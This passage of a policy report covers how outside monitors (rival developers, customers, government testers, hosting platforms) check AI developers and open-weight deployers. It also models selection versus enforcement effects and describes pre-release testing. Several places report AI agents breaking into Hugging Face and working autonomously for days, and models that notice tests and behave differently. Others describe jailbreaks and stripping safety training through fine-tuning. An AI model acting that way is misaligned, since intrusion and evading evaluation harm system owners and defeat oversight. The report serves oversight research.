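# How third-party monitoring changes the conduct of AI developers and open-weight deployers, and how to measure it

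## Who monitors AI developers and deployers, and at what point

In third-party monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI), outsiders check the people and organisations that build or use AI models. The monitor may be a rival company, a business customer, a government institute, a non-profit laboratory or a website that distributes models. Screening takes place before a model is released, or before a particular person gets access to it. Enforcement comes afterwards and consists of detecting bad conduct, putting pressure on whoever is responsible, and imposing penalties.

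An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text, code or images. A developer is an organisation that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China. A deployer is a person or organisation that runs, adapts or redistributes a model for some use, such as a bank whose engineers write code with it or a hobbyist who retrains an image generator and posts the result. Many organisations are both, and the distinction is partly a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the most capable systems, counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends someone else's model by further training. For monitoring, it is more useful to separate whoever controls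 the first release from everyone who comes later, so a firm that retrains a downloaded model counts as a deployer.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to its servers or a partner's. Users can download an open-weight model's weights and run them on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code. Users usually download the weights from a hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, the central repository for open models, or Civitai, which specialises in image generators. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government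 testing body, that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

### From training to use

DeepSeek is a convenient example because it offers models both as an online service and as downloadable weights, and in December 2026 it published the conditions for each. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) outlines the conditions, and 刘 (2026) describes the procedure in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

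Before release, DeepSeek grades a model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the frontier models that companies offer only through channels they control. A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model is at level L1, and DeepSeek may publish its weights after the usual safety evaluation. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier is at L2 and needs further risk analysis, mitigation and approval. A model that matches or beats the frontier is at L3, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines. Because the levels are relative, a model at L2 drops to L1 when another company publishes a stronger open-weight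 model, even though the first model is no safer than before.

An ethics committee decides on approval at L2 and above. Its seven or more members come from DeepSeek's own management, security, legal, policy and technical teams, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Some American developers regularly invite outsiders to take part at this stage. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company began giving outside teams early versions of its models with GPT-4. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems developers then fixed before release.

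The next opportunity comes when someone asks for access. An online service can require an account, ask who the customer is and refuse access. For downloadable weights, the equivalent is gated access, which requires users to accept terms, prove their identity or obtain approval before downloading. Özcan and colleagues recommend gated access for models beyond a set danger threshold, with downloads limited to credentialed researchers, an approach based on biomedical data repositories such as UK Biobank. Most open-weight releases have no such gate, so this opportunity never arises.

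After release, anyone can test the public version. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025. The list of evaluations that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes these tests as having "no company involvement" and METR's evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. Outsiders can also investigate after an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit examined what happened and spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

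Removal and penalties come last. A provider can close an account, and a hosting platform can take a model down, as Civitai has done with models that imitate real people. A state can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

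### Three kinds of monitor

A monitor's position mostly determines what it can accomplish at any of these stages. Peers are rival developers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of an OpenAI page about the exercise. Downstream users are the firms and individuals who build on a model or work with it. Outside bodies are everyone else, including government institutes, regulators, independent laboratories, journalists and hosting platforms.

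| Monitor | What it can see | What it can do | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer (rival developer) | Public models, published test results and safety policies; the full weights where the rival publishes them | Test a rival's model and publish the result; match, exceed or criticise its commitments | Unreleased models, training data, use inside the company, customers' requests |
| Downstream user | The model's behaviour in its own product; the supplier's documentation; the weights, if open | Test before adopting, write conditions into a contract, report faults, change supplier | Tests that the developer ran and kept private; other customers' use |
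| Outside body | Public models; internal models, records and staff where the developer consents or the law compels it; uploads and download counts, for a hosting platform | Publish findings, advise against release, take a model down, fine or sue, depending on the body | Whatever the developer withholds; work at developers that do not take part; the use of a copy after download |

Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and they expect this to become a worse basis over time. A developer may use its most dangerous system only internally, or offer a version with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and a test of the public product would miss both. Developers can partly solve this problem by agreeing to give assessors internal access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google,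 Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, along with non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could disclose only the non-public details that the companies approved, so its readers saw much less than it did and cannot tell how much was left out.

Downstream users monitor the developer and, as deployers, may be monitored themselves. Their strongest tool is to switch to another model. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. Price drove that decision, which should temper hopes that customers will discipline developers over safety. The move also meant that Anthropic and OpenAI could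 no longer see the engineers' requests. In the same article, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says the business that deploys a system is responsible for securing it, whichever kind of model it uses.

### What changes when the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier for outsiders to examine but makes its deployers harder to monitor. An auditor with the full weights can retrain the model as an attacker would and measure the worst outputs that result. This requires the developer's permission if the model is closed, but only the necessary hardware if it is open. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates such full-access audits as one of the two most important techniques for managing open models.

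The first difficulty with open-weight deployers is that a developer cannot recall released weights. A developer can correct a fault in a closed model for every customer at once, because every request passes through servers that it or a partner controls. Once people have downloaded a set of weights, they can keep the copies and pass them on. Withdrawing the file from a hosting platform only slows the spread, though the institute adds that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

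Open-weight models can also lose their safeguards. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate from the weights, so a downloaded DeepSeek model does not include them, and the company tests candidates for open release without them for that reason. Refusals trained into the weights are included in the download, but a user can undo current versions in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better. In experiments by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it was over ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which even ordinary retraining for harmless purposes eroded the safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage. An audit of the original model is therefore weak evidence about modified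 versions.

No one keeps a central record of how open-weight models are used. A platform's download count does not show who ran a model, for what purpose, or how many further copies they made.

The remaining leverage is over distribution. Hosting platforms can require identification and scan, label or remove files. These measures reach a large share of casual users because so many people use the same few sites. By July 2025 Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models. A commercial scanner working with the platform has found vulnerabilities in thousands of open models, but it checks files for problems such as hidden backdoors and cannot detect how people use the models. Licences also provide some leverage. Meta's licence for its open-weight models forbade military use, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues take the case as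 proof that licence terms offer little practical protection once weights are public. A licence can still bind an identifiable company with assets and something to lose in court. Governments face a similar limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

If someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network, the request goes to the provider's servers, where a filter may block it. If the filter misses it, the provider may have a log that ties the request to an account and a payment card. Staff can find the request a week later while looking into similar ones, close the account and pass the records to the police. An auditor with access to the logs could also work out how often the filter fails.

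With a downloaded copy, the same person can delete any filters, train away the refusals and work offline. The developer learns nothing, and the hosting platform records at most one more download. The first outsider with any evidence is the victim of an intrusion, and that evidence may not show which model helped, or whether one did. If the user then posts the altered model online, the platform can remove it, and that may be the only point at which a monitor has something to act on.

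Many cases fall between closed hosted models and open models that users run themselves. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can keep logs just as a closed provider can, although the developer has no right to them. A user who loses an account on a hosted service can download an open model the same day, so a drop in misuse on the service may reflect displacement, meaning that the misuse has moved elsewhere instead of stopping.

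### The position in late 2026

At the largest American developers, outside assessment is voluntary and the companies heavily influence its terms. In November, for instance, OpenAI admitted four research organisations as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Their access is narrower than its chief executive had promised, according to researchers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Binding powers over developers have begun to appear in the European Union, under its AI Act, and in some American states. The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act states that misuse of open-weight models is hard to follow after release, and encourages developers to add safeguards before then. Deployers face little systematic checking anywhere. Brundage and colleagues propose one of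 the most ambitious audit schemes, but even they confine it to developers and largely to closed models.

If developers who admit outside testers have fewer serious faults than those who do not, the gap could have several causes. The testing may have made them more careful. Government testers have found faults that developers then fixed, which is evidence of this, although a company's own staff might have caught some of them later. Developers also choose whether to admit testers, and a company confident in its safety work has less reason to refuse. The two groups can differ in other ways too. In METR's list of evaluations, the partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American companies that entered with closed models, while the uninvolved companies are Chinese and publish weights.

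The same problem arises with deployers. A platform that checks identity before a download will probably see less abuse among the people it admits even if nobody's behaviour changes, because people with something to hide will go elsewhere. The selection effect is the part of a difference in conduct that comes from who volunteered or gained entry, and the enforcement effect is the part that comes from the same actors behaving differently because someone is watching.

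The distinction matters more to a regulator than to a customer. Brundage and colleagues argue that without credible audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. An audit that distinguishes the two helps a customer choose between them, even if it improves neither. A regulator deciding whether to make audits compulsory needs to know how the developers who never volunteered would respond, and the volunteers' good record may not predict this.

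## Defining the conduct and the effects to be measured

To find out whether monitoring changed a developer's behaviour, a regulator needs to measure that behaviour in the same way with and without the monitor. Conduct here means what an actor chooses to do or not do, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised before a release or fixed a fault that a tester reported, and whether a deployer complied with a licence. It excludes how capable the model is, and also how much harm follows, since a careless firm can avoid causing harm for years by luck. Most attempts to quantify developers' conduct rely on company documents, some of which contain promises and some of which describe past actions.

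### Scoring companies from their documents

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as safety testing, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Apple signed the following year. The White House set up no way to check compliance, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check it from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, with a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team settled disagreements. Their method follows the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers annually on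 how much they disclose.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple came last at 13.3%, and the mean was 53.3%. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

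A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, and a company may have had good reasons for publishing none. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but describing those defences in detail can help a thief, and some of the companies hardly develop models and had few weights to protect. A company could also score well without taking any action. The best result for any commitment was 92.2%, on watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images, where many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models. Wang and colleagues also credited constructive steps even where a company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

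The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But the final scores split almost evenly between yes and no, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect.

Small disputes can also change the averages substantially. The paper's abstract gives the average for weight security as 17%, while the body gives 22.9%. The difference is due to one company, Palantir, which scores zero on that commitment in one part of the paper and 100% in another. Weighting also affects a company's score. IBM scores 53% if each indicator counts equally and 44% if each commitment does.

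The biggest omission for anyone studying the effect of monitoring is a baseline. Wang and colleagues measured what companies had published by the end of 2024 and have no comparable score from before the commitments. They recommend that companies report regularly on what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing changed anything.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the promises companies make in their safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out which dangers it will test for, what results would trigger extra safeguards and who decides. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, rated 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion received a score from 0% (no mention)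 to 100% (the highest possible standard), and firm commitments earned more than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

The rating was first published in December 2025. Its 2026 revision gives overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. These are far below the White House scores, but the benchmark is deliberately aspirational. A hypothetical company that copied the best provision in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, which is a more useful comparison. All 12 companies scored zero on one criterion that matters a great deal for outside monitoring, because none promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

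The sample includes only companies that had published a framework, as they had promised to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six other signatories had not published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published, so the median for the industry would be lower. The raters were also not entirely independent, since SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Because the criteria cover whether a framework describes a process, a company could score well even if it set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything.

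Another approach is to ask experts for an overall judgement. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a panel graded eight companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The evidence included a company survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement, reports that five of the companies answered it for the first time. Four companies appear in all three assessments.

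| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Expert grades (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C+ (2.31) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ (2.67) |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C (2.08) |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D (1.10) |

OpenAI and Anthropic do well on every measure. Google is clearly ahead of Meta in the first and last columns. It is a point behind in the middle column because Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could occur and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Since the ranking of the two companies depends on the measure, an evaluator needs to choose the measure before seeing the results. Otherwise it will be too easy to find one on which a favoured monitoring scheme seems to have worked.

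### What a company publishes and what it does

In February 2026, whether a developer had followed its own safety plan became a legal question. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to prevent models with "high" cyber capability from deceiving their operators or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at that level, without those safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

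OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only if the model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for extended periods), and that this model had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had only proxies for long-range autonomy, not a definitive test. Someone scoring whether the company followed its plan would thus have to interpret the plan and then trust a measurement that the company itself regards as provisional. An honest scorer would report a score under each reading.

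The same safeguard came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had worked alone for days, which would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower reading. Several experts thought the models had also reached the framework's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had committed to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The founder of the Midas Project agreed on a plain reading but said the definition left room for dispute. OpenAI did not say whether the models had crossed the threshold, and promised a technical report.

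Stelling and colleagues describe a clearer case. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. The model's results in cyber tests also exceeded thresholds in the draft framework, and the final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds. Conversely, a company may have stronger practices than it is willing to put in writing.

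A monitor can affect a company's documents and its practices separately. Suppose a company follows 80% of the practices on a list and publishes evidence for half of those. If only practices with published evidence count, it scores 40%. If a critical report then persuades it to publish evidence for three quarters of the practices it follows, its score rises to 60% even though its practices have not changed.

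Penalties can instead lead companies to weaken their frameworks. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and a company can avoid them by doing more or by promising less. Promising less would lower its framework score while bringing its promises closer to its practice. Some frameworks had already become vaguer before the law took effect. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers access to certain material. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues accept that the companies may have made such changes because they learned something, or may have changed only what they disclose.

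### Baseline care, responsiveness and pressure

Even a good score cannot by itself separate the selection effect from the enforcement effect. A simple formula helps:

conduct = baseline care + responsiveness × pressure, or y = θ + σe

Here y is the probability that an actor complies with a given rule, θ (theta) is the probability that it would comply if nobody were watching, e is the pressure from the monitor, and σ (sigma) is how much the actor's conduct changes per unit of pressure. The formula comes from *Referrals* (Bryan, Karlan and Zinman, 2015), a study of a credit experiment in South Africa, where it gives the probability that a borrower repays a loan.

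It is a simplification. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a company that already complies 95% of the time can improve by at most five percentage points. A company's responsiveness may also differ from one monitor to the next, since a company that ignores a volunteer tester may answer a regulator's letter the same day. In Bryan and colleagues' model, people also choose how much pressure to apply based on how responsive they believe the other person to be. If AI monitors do the same, the companies most likely to respond will tend to receive the most pressure, and the apparent effect of monitoring will overstate its effect on the others.

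Now suppose that a gate may or may not screen applicants for a model, and that checks may or may not follow. With neither, average compliance is the average baseline care of all applicants. With the gate alone, it is the average baseline care of those admitted. With checks alone, everyone's average baseline care stays the same, and the average response to checks comes on top. With both, compliance is the baseline care of the admitted group plus that group's own average response. Subtracting one average from another gives three quantities:

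- The selection effect is the average θ of admitted applicants minus the average θ of all applicants.
- The enforcement effect is the average σe of all applicants.
- The interaction is the average σe of admitted applicants minus the average σe of all applicants.

The three effects add up to the joint effect of the gate and the checks. Bryan and colleagues call the interaction "selection on malleability", because it depends on whether screening lets in people who are easier or harder to influence. They give reasons to expect either. People who are already careful have less room to improve, and pressure may even put off those who were acting on principle. But people who care most about doing right may also care most about what others think of them, which would make them more responsive.

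The formula helps interpret one result in the White House study. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other companies averaged 40.7%. Membership may have made companies more careful, and the forum does publish technical reports to help members meet such commitments. The forum may also have attracted companies that were already careful, or that publish more. Four of the six members founded the forum in the month they signed the commitments, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that baseline differences explain a similar gap between the first companies to sign, which averaged 69.0%, and the second group, which averaged 44.6%.

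### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer offers an open-weight model that 1,000 people would apply for if there were no obstacles. Of these, 800 are careful, and 90% of them comply with the licence. The other 200 are careless, and 40% of them comply. That gives 720 compliant users from the first group and 80 from the second, or 80% overall.

A gate then refuses 100 careless applicants and, by mistake, 40 careful ones, leaving 760 careful and 100 careless users. Nobody's behaviour changes, but careless people now make up 11.6% of users instead of 20%, which brings compliance to 84.2%. If the developer drops the gate and introduces checks, compliance rises from 90% to 92% among careful users and from 40% to 70% among careless ones, so σe is 2 points for a careful user and 30 for a careless one.

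| Arrangement | People with the model | Compliant | In breach | Compliance | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, no checks | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80.0% | – |
| Gate only | 860 | 724 | 136 | 84.2% | 4.2 |
| Checks only | 1,000 | 876 | 124 | 87.6% | 7.6 |
| Gate and checks | 860 | 769 | 91 | 89.4% | 9.4 |

The selection effect is 4.2 points and the enforcement effect is 7.6, which add up to 11.8. Together, the gate and the checks gain only 9.4 points because they work mainly on the same people. The gate turns away half of the careless applicants, who would have responded most to checks. The average response to checks is therefore only 5.3 points among admitted applicants, compared with 7.6 among all applicants. The interaction is the difference, about −2.3 points.

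The gate sorts users exactly as well with checks as without them, but it raises the average less because the checks narrow the gap between careful and careless users. Without checks, the two groups are 50 points apart, so removing careless users raises the average quickly. With checks, they are 22 points apart, and the gate adds only 1.8 points. An evaluator who compared a gated and an ungated platform while both were running checks would find that 1.8-point difference and might wrongly conclude that the gate barely sorts users.

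The interaction can also be positive. Suppose that checks raise careful users from 90% to 98% and careless ones only from 40% to 42%, as they might if the careless group were determined abusers who expect to avoid detection. The gate and checks together would then add 11.5 points, slightly more than their separate gains, which total 11.0. Both patterns are plausible for open-weight models. A small firm that never read the licence will probably respond to a warning, but someone who has stripped out a model's safeguards to write malware probably won't.

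All these figures assume that someone observes every breach. In practice, monitoring changes how many are detected. If ordinary complaints reveal one breach in ten, a platform with neither gate nor checks will record 20 of its 200 breaches and appear to have 98% compliance. If checks reveal half, the same platform will record 62 of the 124 breaches that remain and appear to have 93.8% compliance, so its record will look worse even though its users are behaving better. An evaluator can avoid this error by measuring conduct separately from the monitor's findings, for example by inspecting a random sample of users in the same way under both arrangements.

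### Anticipation, learning and displacement

People may change their conduct before a check takes place because they know it is coming. In the formula, the pressure e then rises above zero before the checks begin. If news of the checks has already raised compliance in the example from 80% to 84%, a study that starts measuring the day before they begin will find a gain of 3.6 points instead of 7.6. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. If the law prompted it, a study that treated January 2026 as the start of enforcement would count this effect in the "before" period. Measuring from the date when companies first had reason to expect the rule is safer.

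Gates create the same problem. A firm that must show its security arrangements to obtain a model may improve them in order to qualify, and this change in behaviour then looks like selection of firms that were already careful. Other firms may never apply because they expect a refusal. The comparison group therefore has to be everyone who would have wanted the model without the gate, as in the example, and a platform's list of applicants will not include them all.

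Learning differs from both because it requires no pressure. A tester tells a developer about a fault, and the developer fixes it because it would always have wanted to. The check raises θ, and the improvement should last after the monitor leaves. Learning could explain part of the careless users' rise from 40% to 70%, since some people break licences without knowing it. If a notice with no penalty would have brought them to 52%, then 2.4 of the 7.6 points come from information, and a mailing list could have achieved those at almost no cost.

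Ratings combine public pressure with advice. Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will shame companies into improving, and they also give each company specific suggestions on every criterion. If a company's framework improves after the rating, the public score and the suggestions are equally good explanations. Sending the suggestions privately to some companies and publishing the scores of others would help separate the two effects, although with 12 companies the result would be very uncertain.

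Displacement can raise a platform's compliance rate without changing anyone's conduct. Suppose that all 140 refused applicants obtain a copy of the model from another site and use it as they would have used the original. Of the 40 careful applicants, 36 comply, and of the 100 careless ones, 40 do. Adding these 76 to the 724 compliant users on the gated platform gives 800 out of 1,000, or 80.0%, the same as with no gate. The platform can truthfully report 84.2% because it counts only its own 860 users, but 200 people are still in breach, 64 of them using the copy from the other site.

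Adding the gate to checks can lower overall compliance. If all the refused applicants get copies where nobody checks, compliance is 84.5% with the gate and checks, compared with 87.6% with checks alone. This is because the gate moves 100 careless people, who are the most likely to respond to checks, out of the monitor's reach. On the platform, 91 people are in breach with the gate and checks, compared with 124 with checks alone. In this example, the gate therefore reduces the total number of people in breach only if fewer than about 52% of those it refuses find a copy elsewhere, assuming that careful and careless people are equally likely to.

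Checks alone can also drive people away. If 50 careless users leave when the checks begin and behave the same way elsewhere, the platform's compliance rises to 88.5%, higher than if they had stayed, while compliance among all 1,000 people is only 86.1%. A hosted service can easily calculate the first figure from its own records. Calculating the second requires finding out what the 50 did next, and with downloadable weights there may be no record of that.

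## Outside testing of developers before release

Before a release, a developer can still repair, postpone or cancel a model. With an open-weight model, this is its last chance, so outside testers can prevent the most harm at this stage. Developers allow this testing voluntarily. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in October 2026 that no law required outside evaluations and that the EU's AI Act only recommended them.

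### From scope to decision

Outside testing begins with an agreement on scope, meaning the questions the testers will try to answer. They may measure what a model can do in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, look for bad behaviour such as lying, try to break the safeguards, or review the company's own tests. The developer usually makes the final decision on scope. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

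The testers then need access, which at a minimum means using a nearly finished model much as a customer would. Better access can include versions without safeguards, the raw text of the model's reasoning, or copies saved at earlier points in training. Time is often the tightest limit. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI to examine the company's Astra model over five business days before release. It narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An official at Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

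Evaluators give the model questions and tasks and judge what it does, while "red teams" act as attackers. Any fault they find is real, but finding none is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a clean result even harder to interpret.

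The testers report to the developer, often under a non-disclosure agreement. One of OpenAI's seven principles gives the company time to fix problems before the testers publish them. The delay protects users until a problem is fixed, but it also gives the developer a chance to influence the wording. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

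The developer then decides what to change. It can add a filter, train the model further, restrict a feature or improve its own tests. Ideally the testers also test the repaired version, because a fix that stops one attack may not stop a slightly different one. The developer also decides whether to release the model, and testers who disagree can at most say so in public, if their contract lets them.

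### Where conduct can change

A company that expects government experts to attack its safeguards has a reason to attack them itself first. Outside testers will miss this effect because they see only the version they receive. If the company has already fixed most of the faults, the testers will find little, and the test will look useless even though it prompted the fixes. Detecting the effect would require internal records of how the company prepared similar models when it expected an outside test and when it didn't.

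Repairs are easier to observe, but counting them exaggerates the testers' contribution, since the developer's own staff would have found some of the faults. Before the test starts, the developer could deposit a sealed list of the faults it knows about and its plans for each. If the testers then report ten faults and four are on the list, they discovered six. They might also deserve credit for any of the other four that the developer had not planned to fix.

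A bad result can also delay a release. To measure the delay, an evaluator needs to know the planned release date before the tests begin, and companies rarely announce one. Without that date, an outsider cannot tell a delay made for safety reasons from one caused by a shortage of computing power or a wish to launch after a rival.

Finally, a developer with a worrying model can refuse outside testing, give testers less time or exclude an awkward subject. The selection effect arises even among developers who admit testers, because some allow much more thorough testing than others.

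### What testers found and what developers did

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day after they were reported. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version, so the early access helped mainly by teaching its staff how the system worked.

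The British institute worked more continuously. From May 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse every week with non-public tools, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account. Weekly testing lets the developer repair safeguards and the testers check the repairs many times, which a single test just before launch does not.

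In 2026, six hours of expert effort was enough for the institute to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the model's safeguards on cyberattacks in general. OpenAI says that it dealt with the problem and that its own testing confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was unable to test the final version properly. The discovery evidently led OpenAI to act, but no outsider confirmed that the fix worked. Counts of fixes should therefore separate those that the developer reported from those that a tester verified.

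The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is unusually well documented. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with open weights in August 2025. Because it could not recall the weights after release, its researchers first tested what an attacker could do with them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe this "malicious fine-tuning", in which they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even after this training, the larger model did not reach the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety framework.

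OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered a recommendation only if it was relevant to catastrophic risk, improved the tests or added new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data that could be obtained. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

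| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | All adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full capabilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Further evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted nine adopted recommendations, one more than METR did. The difference may be the urgent item that METR considers only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted 83% of the urgent recommendations and 27% of the rest (three of 11). OpenAI may have prioritized the most important recommendations, but METR may also have marked as urgent those that any careful researcher would have accepted.

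Some of the changes were substantial. Another OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, so its result on the fourth was especially important. That test, ProtocolQA, involves finding errors in laboratory procedures. METR asked for more checks on it. OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overstated models' performance, then retested all the models. The correction made the models look less dangerous. Outside review can therefore improve a developer's measurements without making the developer more cautious.

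The partly addressed item was METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, which it did not disclose. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI measured the model but not how close the result came to the threshold.

A reader could look for the effects of METR's advice by comparing OpenAI's draft with the published paper. METR had compared the two in its discussion of the thresholds, but its non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the post. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR says its conclusions did not change. Even a full comparison would not have shown what OpenAI would have revised without the advice, but it would have been much better evidence than a count of recommendations.

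### Evaluators inside the company

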